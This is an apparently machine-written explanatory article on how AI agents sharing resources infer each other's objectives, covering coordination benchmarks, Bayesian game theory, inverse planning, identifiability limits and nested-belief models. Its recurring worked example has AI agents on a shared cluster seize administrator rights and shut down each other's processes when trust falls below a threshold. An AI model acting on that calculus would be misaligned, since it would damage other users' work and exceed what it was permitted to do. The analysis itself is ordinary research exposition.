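# How interacting AI agents infer each other's objectives under time pressure and imperfect information

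## What agents need to know about each other

AI agents that share a resource often have to guess each other's objectives, because each one takes instructions from its own user and cannot see anyone else's. Suppose two developers each have an agent working in the same code repository. One developer wants a sorting routine to ignore capitalization. The other, who may not know that the first exists, wants the same routine to offer descending order. A single piece of code could satisfy both, but an agent that considers only its own request when rewriting the routine will quite likely produce something that conflicts with the other's version. To avoid this, each agent needs some idea of what the other is trying to do. Mutual modelling means that each agent forms a picture of the other's objectives and of what the other thinks.

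*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the sorting example to introduce 155 paired coding tasks of this kind, and reports results for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of them. When one agent received both requests, it satisfied both in 62% of the tasks where the requests required incompatible changes to the same code, and in 86% of the tasks where two separate pieces of work only had to fit together. When two agents worked at the same time with one request each, the rates were 16% and 57%. When each agent was also told that it had a peer, the rates were 26% and 60%, and neither gain was statistically significant. With the best of several message channels, the rates were 32% and 77%.

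Giving each agent the other's exact request, a message channel and an instruction to solve both problems nearly closed the gap, with results of 56% and 83%. Because the instruction also changed the agents' task, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing the other's objective. Still, from these results, knowing what another agent wants seems far more useful than knowing only that it exists.

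### The basic vocabulary

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions based on them. A language-model agent runs a language model, a program trained to continue text, in a loop. The model reads a description of the situation and writes some reasoning and a command. Ordinary software then carries out the command and returns the result to the model as more text. *AECP* (2026), a paper on communication between coding agents, describes them as extending this loop of reasoning, acting and observing to navigating a repository, editing files, and running and testing code.

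In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a tool for messaging each other in plain language and let both act at any time. Pairs built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were strong models in 2025, completed 25% of their tasks, about half the rate of one agent working alone. One recurring cause of failure was that agents had wrong expectations about their partner's plans, so being able to ask does not guarantee that an agent will understand what its partner intends to do.

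An objective is what an agent is trying to bring about. For calculation, it helps to write the objective as a table that gives each possible outcome a score, with higher scores for better outcomes. A language model's objective comes from its instructions and the dispositions it acquired in training. The model is unlikely to contain such a table, but the table can summarize how it tends to choose, accurately only to the extent that it chooses consistently. A belief is a probability the agent assigns to something it cannot see. For a language model, this is also a summary of how it tends to choose, with the same limit on its accuracy.

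An agent with a belief about what the others will do can calculate the expected score of each of its own actions by multiplying the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The action with the highest expected score is its best response to that belief. An equilibrium is a combination of actions, one for each agent, in which each agent's action is a best response to the others' actions.

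A game can have several equilibria. Suppose one agent writes a lookup function while another writes the code that calls it. The program works equally well if both assume the function returns a list or both assume it returns a dictionary, but it breaks if their assumptions differ. The two working combinations are equally good equilibria, so neither agent can tell from the scores which one the other has assumed.

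### Hidden moves and hidden objectives

The agents in the repository lack two kinds of information. Each may be unable to see the edits the other has made so far, and each doesn't know what the other's developer asked for. Game theorists call the first imperfect information and the second incomplete information. The economist John Harsanyi warned against confusing the two in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). He used imperfect information to mean not knowing some of the moves players have already made, and incomplete information to mean not knowing some of the rules of the game, which include what the players want, can do and know. Poker players have imperfect information because they know what everyone at the table wants but can't see each other's cards. A child playing chess with a parent sees every move but has incomplete information if the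 child doesn't know whether the parent is trying to win.

In the 1960s, game theorists could analyze hidden moves but had made little progress with hidden objectives. Harsanyi attributed the lack of progress to an infinite regress. Agent A's best action depends on what A thinks B wants. It also depends on what A thinks B thinks A wants, because B will act on that, and then on what A thinks B thinks A thinks B wants, and so on.

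His solution was to imagine a lottery, held before the game begins, that draws a type for each player. The type fixes everything private about that player: its scores, its resources, and its information about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds. B's unknown objective is then the result of a past chance event that A did not see, which turns incomplete information into imperfect information. One table of probabilities over combinations of types replaces the endless series of expectations about expectations.

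Other kinds of ignorance can be modelled the same way. If A does not know whether B has a certain option, A can allow for a type of B that has the option but would never use it because its score would be too low.

In its basic form, Harsanyi's theory requires that a single lottery could have produced every player's beliefs. He extended it to players whose beliefs don't meet this condition, and these may well include two AI agents trained differently by different companies. Someone also has to list the types each agent could be, and an objective missing from that list has zero probability, however the other agent behaves.

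Harsanyi's players are given their list. People seem to produce something like it for themselves, using what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others to understand and predict their behaviour. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews the main accounts of how this ability works. According to theory-theory, people form hypotheses about other minds and test them against experience, roughly as scientists would. According to simulation theory, people imagine having another person's beliefs and desires, then use their own reasoning to work out what they would do. Simulation should be easy for an AI agent that faces a copy of the same model, but it depends on using the right desires, and an agent that uses its own will expect others to want what it wants. Researchers dispute whether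 language models have a robust theory of mind. Most of those covered in Cuzzolin's review are sceptical, one of them after finding that trivial changes to a standard puzzle made models fail, though the models named in the review, such as GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

### Restraint or attack

In the two coding studies, no agent stood to gain by damaging the other's work. The difficulty was making two legitimate jobs fit together. The problem is harder when the other agent might gain from doing damage, and a small game with fixed scores shows why.

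Agents A and B share a resource, such as a computing cluster. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain itself or attack. Restraint might mean keeping to its own share of the cluster and leaving the other agent's work alone. An attack might mean shutting down the other agent's processes before the other can do the same. Each agent is either a cooperator or an exploiter, and knows only its own type.

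| Type and action | Score if the other restrains itself | Score if the other attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Cooperator attacks | 3 | 2 |
| Exploiter restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Exploiter attacks | 5 | 2 |

The two types differ in only one payoff. A cooperator would rather share the resource peacefully (4) than take advantage of a partner that holds back (3), while an exploiter would rather take advantage (5). Both types do worst when they hold back and the other agent attacks.

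That one entry makes the exploiter easy to predict. If the other agent restrains itself, attacking earns the exploiter 5 and restraint earns 4. If the other agent attacks, attacking earns 2 and restraint earns 0. Attacking earns more either way, so the exploiter attacks whatever it expects the other agent to do.

A cooperator's choice hangs on its belief. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the other agent restraining itself. The expected scores are

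- for restraint: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- for attack: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

A cooperator restrains itself only if it thinks the probability *p* that the other agent will do the same is at least 2/3, because restraint is at least as good as attack only when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2.

Let *m* be the probability that the cooperator gives to the other agent being an exploiter. Exploiters never restrain themselves, so *p* can be at most 1 − *m*. If *m* is above 1/3, *p* must be below 2/3, and the cooperator attacks. Suppose A and B are both cooperators and each puts *m* at 0.4. Then *p* is at most 0.6, and even at 0.6 restraint has an expected score of 2.4 and attack 2.6, so both attack. Each scores 2, although both calculated correctly and each would have scored 4 if both had shown restraint.

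Scholars of war have long called this structure the security dilemma. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) analyse two players who may each be a "normal" type, which ranks outcomes as the cooperator does, or a "bad" type, which always takes the aggressive action. They score peace as 1 and conflict as 0. A normal player gets *g* by striking a peaceful opponent and −*l* by staying peaceful while the opponent strikes. They prove that peace can be an equilibrium only if the probability each player assigns to the other being bad is at most (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*). Subtracting 2 from the cooperator's scores and halving the results puts them on this scale, with *g* = 1/2 and *l* = 1, which gives a limit of 1/3.

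The threshold also depends on the payoff for holding back under attack. If that payoff were −2 instead of 0, *l* would be 2, and the highest level of doubt at which peace could last would drop to 1/5.

Doubt below the threshold does not guarantee peace. Mutual attack is an equilibrium of this game at any level of doubt, even zero, because a cooperator that expects an attack does better by attacking (a payoff of 2 rather than 0). With *m* at 0.1, restraint is worthwhile for A only if it believes that a cooperator in B's position would hold back with a probability of about 0.74 or more, since 0.9 × 0.74 is roughly 2/3. A therefore needs some view of what B expects from A, as well as knowledge of what B wants.

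Trust also has to be mutual. Suppose B is certain that A is a cooperator, but A thinks there is a 0.4 chance that B is an exploiter. A attacks because of this doubt. If B is a cooperator and knows about A's doubt, it expects the attack and attacks too. If B doesn't know, it restrains itself and scores 0.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could fall victim to this kind of reasoning, with each one's fear increasing the other's. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found that they can, and with less provocation than the two-type game suggests. In their game, each player chooses whether to acquire weapons, and the types range continuously from players who arm no matter what to players who arm only if they are almost sure that the other will. A very small share of players who always arm is enough to make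 the most nervous of the others arm, which leads the next most nervous to arm, and so on down the range. Under some conditions on how the types are distributed, the only equilibrium is an arms race, no matter how rare the truly aggressive players are.

This chain can't develop with only two types, because there are no intermediate types to link them. A cooperator whose doubt is well under 1/3 can then safely restrain itself if it expects other cooperators to do the same. The clean threshold therefore depends partly on the assumption of two types, and agents whose objectives differ by degrees might need much more trust than it implies.

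For a cooperator that has to choose a move, the work comes in roughly this order:

1. Infer the other agent's objective, revising *m* in the light of what the other has done.
2. Infer what the other agent believes, above all about the cooperator itself, because a frightened cooperator attacks just as an exploiter does.
3. Check the model. An agent can describe its rival correctly and then fail to act on the description, and its builders need some way to find that out.
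4. Signal its own objective, so that the other agent's doubt comes down, in a way that an exploiter would not simply copy.
5. Interpret the signals and actions that come back, some of which will be accidents or the result of someone else's instructions.
6. Act in time, while the other agent is still moving and before the last chance to respond has gone.

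## Inferring an objective from actions, and how finely it can be resolved

A cooperator that puts the probability of facing an exploiter above 1/3 has to attack, so its choice depends on how it estimates that probability. Most of its evidence will be the other agent's past actions. Inverse planning means working backward from an observed action to the objectives that would have made it sensible. Researchers call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning, or inverse game theory when the observed agents are responding to each other.

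The calculation has three steps:

1. List the objectives the other agent might have, and give each a prior probability, meaning how likely it seemed before the action.
2. For each objective, work out how much each available action would be worth to an agent that had it, and turn those values into probabilities of choosing each action.
3. Once the agent has acted, multiply each objective's prior by the probability it gave to that action, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the results are the posterior probabilities.

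The usual formula for step 2 is

P(action | objective) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

where exp(*z*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*, and the value of an action is its expected score. The chance of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value. The parameter β stands for how carefully the agent chooses. At zero it picks at random, and at very high values it almost always picks the best action. With β at 1 and two actions to choose from, an agent takes the one that is worth a point more 73% of the time.

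An agent that fits this formula is called noisily rational. The noise allows for B's mistakes. Without it, a single mistake could reduce the probability A assigns to B's true objective to zero, and no later evidence could raise it again.

The list of possible objectives can be long, although two types are enough for the game of restraint and attack. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) shows how to combine prior knowledge with observed actions into a probability distribution over a whole space of objectives.

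Suppose that A is a cooperator and starts with a probability of 0.2 that B is an exploiter. Before either of them has to choose, B requests administrator rights over the shared cluster. An exploiter could use these rights to shut down A's processes, while a cooperator might want them to clear a stuck job of its own. A estimates that an exploiter would make the request with a probability of 0.6 and a cooperator with a probability of 0.2. The products are

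- for exploiter: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- for cooperator: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

The posterior probability that B is an exploiter is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or about 0.43. B is still more likely to be a cooperator, but 0.43 is above 1/3, so A attacks. A single act changed A's decision, even though one cooperator in five would have done the same thing.

Weaker evidence would also have pushed A over the threshold. With a prior of 0.2, A needs only an act that an exploiter is more than twice as likely to take as a non-exploiter. An exploiter is three times as likely to take this act, so any prior above 1/7 would have been enough.

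The two likelihoods are also guesses about B. With β at 1, they imply that an exploiter values the request about 0.4 points more than staying quiet, while a cooperator values it about 1.4 points less. If A has misjudged how badly a cooperator might need to clear a stuck job, the mistake will carry through to A's decision.

### Working systems

Inverse planning works well when there are few candidate objectives and everything is visible. *Too Many Cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested it in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two or three agents move around a small kitchen, chop vegetables, plate them and deliver the dish. Each agent sees the whole kitchen but can't communicate and doesn't know which job the others are doing.

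In their method, Bayesian Delegation, each candidate is an allocation of agents to jobs, such as one agent chopping the lettuce while the other chops the tomato, or both working on the lettuce. An allocation gets a probability of zero if it includes a job that nobody can start yet, and it starts with more weight if the agents could finish it quickly. At every step, each agent works out how useful everyone's latest move was under each allocation, applies the noisy-rational formula with β at 1.3, and updates its probabilities. It then plans its next move assuming the most likely allocation is correct.

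Across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs using the method took 35.29 steps on average, while pairs that ignored each other's jobs took 71.11. Wang and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the method. Pairs that updated their beliefs but started with all feasible allocations equally likely took 50.42 steps, and pairs that started with the better priors but never learned from each other's actions took 37.58. So for two agents, most of the benefit came from sensible priors. Watching the partner saved about two more steps, which is barely larger than the statistical uncertainty in that difference. Watching helped more with three agents, which took 34.52 steps with updating and 41.34 without.

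Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, found a benefit even with equal priors, in a similar game with 111 human participants. Their agent inferred which job its partner was heading for and gave up any job that the partner was closer to. Compared with an agent that planned just as well but ignored its partner's intentions, it raised the team's score by about 122 points when the partner was a person, 61 when the partner was another inferring agent, and 27 when the partner was an agent that ignored intentions. For comparison, a dish served immediately earned 150 points.

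The noisy-rational formula lets these agents tolerate a partner's wasted moves. They would cope less well with missing observations, because they calculate every likelihood from a complete view of the kitchen. An agent with an outdated idea of where the tomato is would misjudge every move its partner made towards it. The agents also consider only objectives that involve getting the dish served, so they would mistake deliberate obstruction for clumsiness.

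Some objectives vary by degree and can't be reduced to a short list of options. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche, 2026) represents an objective as a set of numerical weights. In a differential game, two players continuously act on the same moving system, as a person and a robot do when they share control of a machine. Each player tries to limit both the system's deviation from where it should be and its own effort, and the weights determine how much each matters. If a player acts optimally, its weights satisfy a linear equation at every moment. Each new measurement therefore gives another such equation, with some noise, and the method updates its estimate like a running regression, without storing past data.

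In one simulation, the method was given only the first 30 samples of a player's behaviour, taken a hundredth of a second apart, and had to predict a six-second run. Bianchin and colleagues simulated 10,000 possible runs and drew an envelope around them. They could then certify, with 99% confidence, that the probability of a run leaving the envelope was at most 5.31%. This guarantee applies to runs generated from the method's beliefs about the player, so it may not hold for a real player if those beliefs are wrong. The simulation also favoured the method, because the prior matched the distribution used to generate the players' weights.

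Noise is less of a problem here because the method's error term covers both bad measurements and lapses by the player. Where observations are missing, the estimate stays uncertain. In a second simulation, after 500 updates, the estimate closely matched the true values for positions the system had visited and remained highly uncertain elsewhere.

An agent with a poor view can also move to get a better one. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer that moves around to find out where another agent is heading. Its example has a single monitor and two goals whose routes share a first stretch. A monitor on the shared stretch will probably detect the agent but won't help tell the goals apart. A monitor just past the fork, on the route to one goal, is informative even if it detects nothing, because that makes the other goal more likely.

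In their experiments, the observer saw only a 5-by-5 patch of a grid, and the other agent was heading for one of three goals by a route that could look inefficient from outside. The observer kept a probability for every combination of goal and position, and updated all of them after every look, including looks that showed an empty patch. On a 20-by-20 grid, with 50 trials per condition, success fell quickly with distance:

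| Observer | Started 3 cells away | 5 cells away | 10 cells away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans its looks several steps ahead | 86% | 60% | 30% |
| Moves towards the other agent's likeliest position | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Moves at random and ignores empty looks | 28% | 16% | 12% |

Planning ahead did worse than simple pursuit at long distances, probably because the search reached only about four steps into the future and rarely got as far as finding the other agent. Treating a failure to see the other agent as evidence of where it is helped more reliably. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same observations to a standard method that discards those failures, it did worse in every configuration. All of these results depend on the assumption that the other agent takes no notice of the observer, which is reasonable when the observer is a drone high above its target, but much less so when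 the other agent is a rival that knows it is being watched.

A can also learn from the absence of a request and from unreliable reports of one. If A would certainly have seen a request for administrator rights and saw none, its probability that B is an exploiter should fall from 0.2 to 0.11. Suppose instead that A relies on a monitor that catches half of all requests and raises a false alarm in a tenth of cases without one. An exploiter would trigger an alert with probability 0.34 and a cooperator with probability 0.18, so an alert raises A's probability to only 0.32. That is just low enough for A to hold back, if it expects other cooperators to do the same. A would have attacked if it had treated the alert as a confirmed request.

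### What behaviour leaves open

Even unlimited observation would not necessarily reveal what B wants, because many objectives can make the same behaviour optimal, as Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the extreme case, an agent that scores every outcome zero has no reason to prefer any action, so its objective is compatible with anything it does. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the objective under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee that the choice is correct. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) more cautiously estimates the entire set of payoffs that fit the behaviour.

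Interaction makes the ambiguity worse. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or go after hares separately. An observer sees both hunt the stag and assumes that they are in equilibrium. It can conclude only that each hunter does at least as well with the stag as with a hare when the other hunts the stag. The remaining payoffs could be anything. In one game that fits, each hunter would go for the stag whatever the other did. In another, each would lose 10 points if both went for hares.

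Two cooperators face a stag hunt in which holding back corresponds to hunting the stag. Suppose A has the records of a thousand rounds in which B and a third agent attacked each other. The records show that B prefers attacking to holding back when it expects an attack, but this is true of both types. The types differ only in what they get for attacking an agent that holds back, and neither agent held back in any of those rounds. A therefore can't tell from the records whether either agent would have preferred peace.

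The same records fit more than one equilibrium. Exploiters attack in all of them, and cooperators also attack in the one where everyone expects an attack. To tell an exploiter from a cooperator who attacks, A would have to know what B expected, which is even harder when the two sides' beliefs don't match.

Freihaut and Ramponi address this problem by assuming that players are noisily rational, which gives their games a single equilibrium. Such players also take every action occasionally, so fewer actions go unobserved. But *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) finds that even under this assumption, some payoffs remain undetermined if players don't explore enough of the available actions. It proposes reporting a set of possible payoffs instead of a single estimate.

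Varied actions aren't enough either if the circumstances are always the same. Suppose B's opponents are always equally likely to hold back or attack. If B is a cooperator, attacking gains it 2 points against an attacker and loses it 1 against an agent that holds back, so on average it gains half a point. A different agent might gain half a point from attacking in either case. That agent would attack even a partner that was certain to hold back, much as an exploiter would, but its average gain is the same as the cooperator's, so at these odds the two behave identically.

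An observer could tell the two agents apart if the probability that opponents hold back were different. If that probability is 0.9 and β is 1, the cooperator attacks about 33% of the time and the other agent 62%, so about eleven observations are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the probability only moves from 0.5 to 0.51, it takes nearly 19,000 observations.

Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, prove general results of this kind for firms that compete over time. A payoff may be recoverable in principle even when rivals' behaviour hardly varies, but the data needed grows very quickly as that variation shrinks. With a tenth of the variation, measuring a payoff that depends on one rival's action takes roughly a hundred times as much data, and measuring one that depends on two rivals jointly takes ten thousand times as much.

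Their example is the effect of Southwest on American Airlines. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters in which both carriers appeared, so there was little evidence of what American would do without it. Even the best-estimated comparison had an uncertainty about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Two agents that have shared a cluster peacefully for months have the same problem. They have plenty of data about each other, but nearly all of it comes from situations in which neither perceived a threat.

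An inferred objective may also fail when circumstances change. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly which objectives lead to the same noisily rational behaviour. As long as nothing changes, all the objectives that fit rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. If actions come to have different consequences, or the agent gives a different weight to the future, the rankings are no longer guaranteed to match, even if the change is tiny.

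Suppose attacks succeed half of the time. One agent scores 4 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, while another scores 2 for any attack. Both value an attack at 2, so they act alike. If both then get a hacking tool that succeeds 90% of the time, an attack becomes worth 3.6 to the first agent but stays worth 2 to the second. A could not have told from their past behaviour which one it was dealing with.

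### Objective or mistake?

So far we have assumed that A knows how B turns its objective into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They were concerned with machines learning what people want, but their argument applies to any agent whose competence is unknown. They describe a person as a reward function, which is the objective, and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the objective into behaviour, including any biases. For any behaviour and any objective, some planner would produce that behaviour from that objective. More observation therefore doesn't help, because an observer could predict every action perfectly and still not know what the person wants.

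Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its objective. In any reasonable programming language, some of the shortest explanations are absurd, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or one who wants only to perform whatever action they are performing. Reversing the objective in the correct explanation, and also reversing the planner so that it seeks the worst outcome instead of the best, gives another explanation that produces the same behaviour and is about equally simple.

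The noisy-rational formula allows this reversal. Behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the value of each action, and flipping the signs of both leaves the product unchanged. An agent that wants peace therefore behaves the same way as one that wants war but reliably picks the wrong action. Everyone who uses the formula assumes β is positive, which is sensible, but no observation of B could establish it.

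Doubling every score and halving β also leaves behaviour unchanged, though this is a milder version of the problem. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out that a careful agent with little at stake looks exactly like a careless one with a lot at stake. They get around this by assuming the overall size of the payoffs is known. If the assumed size is wrong, their method still recovers the payoffs' relative importance, which is often all an observer needs.

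An error in β can change an agent's decision, though, when that decision depends on a threshold. Suppose A finds a log showing that B once attacked a third agent, even though B thought there was a 0.8 probability that the third agent would hold back. At those odds, attacking was worth 1.2 points more than restraint to an exploiter and 0.4 points less to a cooperator. If A sets β at 1, an exploiter would have attacked with a probability of 0.77 and a cooperator with a probability of 0.40. A's estimate that B is an exploiter rises from 0.2 to 0.32, and A can still hold back. If A assumes that B chooses more carefully and sets β at 1.3, the value in the cooking study, those probabilities become 0.83 and 0.37, the estimate rises to 0.36, and A attacks.

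More data would reduce this problem. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer with complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour can be wrong about β and still rank the agent's options correctly. They also prove that any other departure from the noisy-rational formula can make the observer rank the options wrongly. An observer that only needs to identify the best behaviour for the agent can tolerate any pattern of errors in which the agent still takes the best action more often than any other. An observer that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can be misled by any departure from it.

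Systematic mistakes are a more serious worry than random ones because they don't average out. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated poor choices mislead methods that assume errors are random. Suppose a bug makes B send its request for administrator rights three times. If A treats the requests as three independent choices, the probability it assigns to the objective in question rises from 0.2 to 0.43, 0.69 and then 0.87, even though a single fault caused all three requests.

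Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which objectives are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must already share some of these, since people often agree about what someone else wanted and where that person went wrong. Agents also need a source for these assumptions. The cluster example assumes that there are only two types, that both usually do what is better for them, and that A knows all but one of B's payoffs.

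Some of these assumptions may be easier to test for an AI agent than for a person. A developer with access to the model behind B could give it a known objective, put it in the same game many times and count its errors. This would be far better than guessing a value for β, but B might make different errors under its real instructions. Skalse and Abate mention an earlier attempt to learn a model of errors separately from the objective, which ran into significant practical difficulties.

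### Resolving only what matters

Given the results above, A can't realistically recover B's complete objective from its behaviour, but it only needs to know enough to decide whether to hold back. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, judge ambiguity by what the observer will use the inferred objective for. By that standard, A doesn't need to distinguish between two possible objectives if its best response to both is the same.

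In the cluster game, a single payoff can make that difference. Let *x* be B's score for attacking when A holds back, and keep B's other scores fixed. Replacing the cooperator's 3 with *x* changes the earlier threshold from 2/3 to 2/(6 − *x*), as long as *x* is at most 4.

| B's score for attacking an agent that holds back | How sure B must be that A will hold back before it does the same |
| --- | --- |
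| 1 | 40% |
| 3 (cooperator) | 67% |
| 3.5 | 80% |
| 3.9 | 95% |
| 5 (exploiter) | No level is enough |

Setting noise aside, B attacks whether *x* is 5 or 50, so the difference does not matter to A. At 3, however, B is a possible partner, while at 5 it is certain to attack. When *x* is between 3 and 4, knowing B's type is not enough to predict its move, and A also needs to know what B expects A to do. At 3.9, for example, B prefers peace, as a cooperator does, but will attack unless it is almost certain that A will not.

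A could try to find out *x* by probing, much as an observer chooses where to look, but A learns the most about B by looking defenceless, which is dangerous. With β at 1, if B is sure that A will hold back, an exploiter attacks 73% of the time and a cooperator 27%. If B is sure that A will attack, both types attack 88% of the time and A learns nothing.

A could lower the stakes by leaving only a tenth of its share unguarded. But dividing every score by ten affects behaviour the same way as dividing β by ten, so the probabilities of attack become 52.5% and 47.5%. If B attacked, A's estimate would rise only from 0.2 to 0.22. An agent that chooses just as carefully when little is at stake would reveal more than this, unless it recognizes the test. An exploiter that does can leave the small share alone and wait for a larger one.

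## Inferring what the other agent believes about you

A cooperator can know exactly what the other agent wants and still have good reason to attack it. Suppose A and B both want peace. A has read B's instructions and is certain that B is a cooperator, but B starts with a probability of 0.2 that A is an exploiter. A then requests administrator rights over the shared cluster to clear its own stuck job. If B judges such requests by the same estimates that A used earlier, its probability that A is an exploiter rises to 0.43. This is above the limit of 1/3, so B attacks. A can do the same calculation and predict B's attack, so it attacks too.

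A's decision depended on a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what B believes. A could easily be unsure about this too, since B may not have noticed the request. A still attacks if it thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that B noticed.

These doubts also compound. Suppose A thinks there is a 0.2 chance that B is an exploiter and, if B is a cooperator, a 0.2 chance that B is too suspicious of A to hold back. A could still hold back with either doubt alone. Together they leave a probability of at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 that B will hold back, which is below 2/3, so A attacks. A might also worry that B trusts A but fears that A doesn't trust B, and so on. With three such doubts of equal size, A can hold back only if each is below about 13%, and with ten, only if each is below about 4%.

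### Where to stop

In theory, Harsanyi's lottery handles this chain of beliefs about beliefs by making each player's beliefs part of its type, but an agent that has to choose a move needs a chain short enough to calculate.

Level-k models end the chain with an agent that doesn't think about others at all. A level-0 agent picks its move by some simple rule, often at random. A level-1 agent chooses its best response to level 0, a level-2 agent chooses its best response to level 1, and so on. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. A player who takes *k* steps of reasoning knows how common each smaller number of steps is, but ignores the possibility that anyone else thinks as hard. The share of players taking *k* steps is

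f(*k*) = e^(−τ) × τ^*k* / *k*!

where τ is the average number of steps.

One contest illustrates the cognitive hierarchy model. People choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random players average 50, so a one-step player chooses 33. A level-2 player in the simpler model expects everyone to choose 33 and so chooses 22. In the cognitive hierarchy model, when τ, the average number of steps, is 1.5, a two-step player expects 40% random players and 60% one-step players, and chooses 27. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to zero, but real groups typically average between 20 and 35. An average of 1.5 steps fits human behaviour in many games, although the estimate for a group of game theorists in this contest was 3.7.

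In the cluster game, this kind of reasoning makes cooperators attack each other even when each knows the other's type. A step-0 agent holds back half the time. Against such an agent, restraint has an expected score of 2 and attack 2.5, so a one-step cooperator attacks. Agents that take more steps expect even more attacks, so they attack too. With τ at 1.5, 89% of cooperators would attack. Camerer and colleagues found the same pattern in stag hunts where the hare is worth more than half as much as the stag. They also found that larger groups are more likely to end up with the worse outcome, because one defector is enough to spoil the hunt.

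This pessimistic prediction depends on how step-0 agents behave. If they held back 70% of the time, a one-step cooperator would hold back, and so would every cooperator above it. Camerer and colleagues call the assumption that step-0 agents choose randomly a placeholder. For AI agents, a developer could replace it with a measurement of how a given model behaves when it knows nothing about its partner.

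A richer approach is to track the other agent's beliefs as they change. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes one agent acting in a world it can't fully see. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, how each action changes the state, what the agent might observe, how likely each observation is, and the rewards. The agent assigns a probability to every state, updates these after each observation, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

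In a standard example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize lies behind the other. The agent gains 10 for opening the prize's door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It loses 1 each time it listens, and it hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is worthwhile only if the agent is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl isn't enough, but two growls from the same side make it 97% sure.

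Now suppose a second agent can also open doors, and the tiger moves at random whenever a door opens. An ordinary POMDP can only treat the second agent as background noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, make it part of the state instead. In their interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, each state combines a condition of the physical world with a model of the other agent, which can include its objective, abilities and beliefs. After each move, A updates its probabilities as follows:

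1. For each possible model of B, work out what B would have done.
2. Work out how B's action and A's own would have changed the world.
3. Work out what B would then have observed, and how B would have revised its beliefs, including its beliefs about A.
4. Give more weight to the combinations that best predict what A itself has observed.

In the third step, A would consider whether B noticed the request for administrator rights and what B now thinks of A. The framework assumes that agents can't directly read or change each other's models. This may not hold for software agents, since an agent that gained access to another's instructions could do both.

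Beliefs of unlimited depth can't in general be computed exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also define a version with a fixed number of levels. A level-0 agent treats others as noise, and an agent at a higher level considers models from the levels below it. With at most *M* models at each level, solving the problem at level *l* means solving on the order of *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Solving even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the number of moves is limited, so no efficient general method is known. When the number of moves is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case.

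Some methods reduce the computation needed. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) approximates the nested beliefs with random samples. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent's behaviour as if that agent could see everything, which takes much less computation and works well when the agent has good sensors. It would work badly for A in our example, because A is mainly unsure whether B saw the request.

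An agent that reasons through a fixed number of levels may also fail to predict a rival that reasons more deeply. Adding levels doesn't permanently solve this. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that an agent with no limit on levels would have to model the other agent's model of itself, which leads to an impossibility result similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Equilibrium avoids the chain by requiring everyone's expectations to be correct. But the cluster game has two equilibria even between known cooperators, so A still doesn't know what to expect. An equilibrium also gives an agent no guidance when the others don't seem to be following it. Hypergames, which *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) formalizes, don't require correct expectations. Each player has its own version of the game, which may be wrong about the payoffs, the available actions or even who is playing. A player may also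 have beliefs about the other players' versions.

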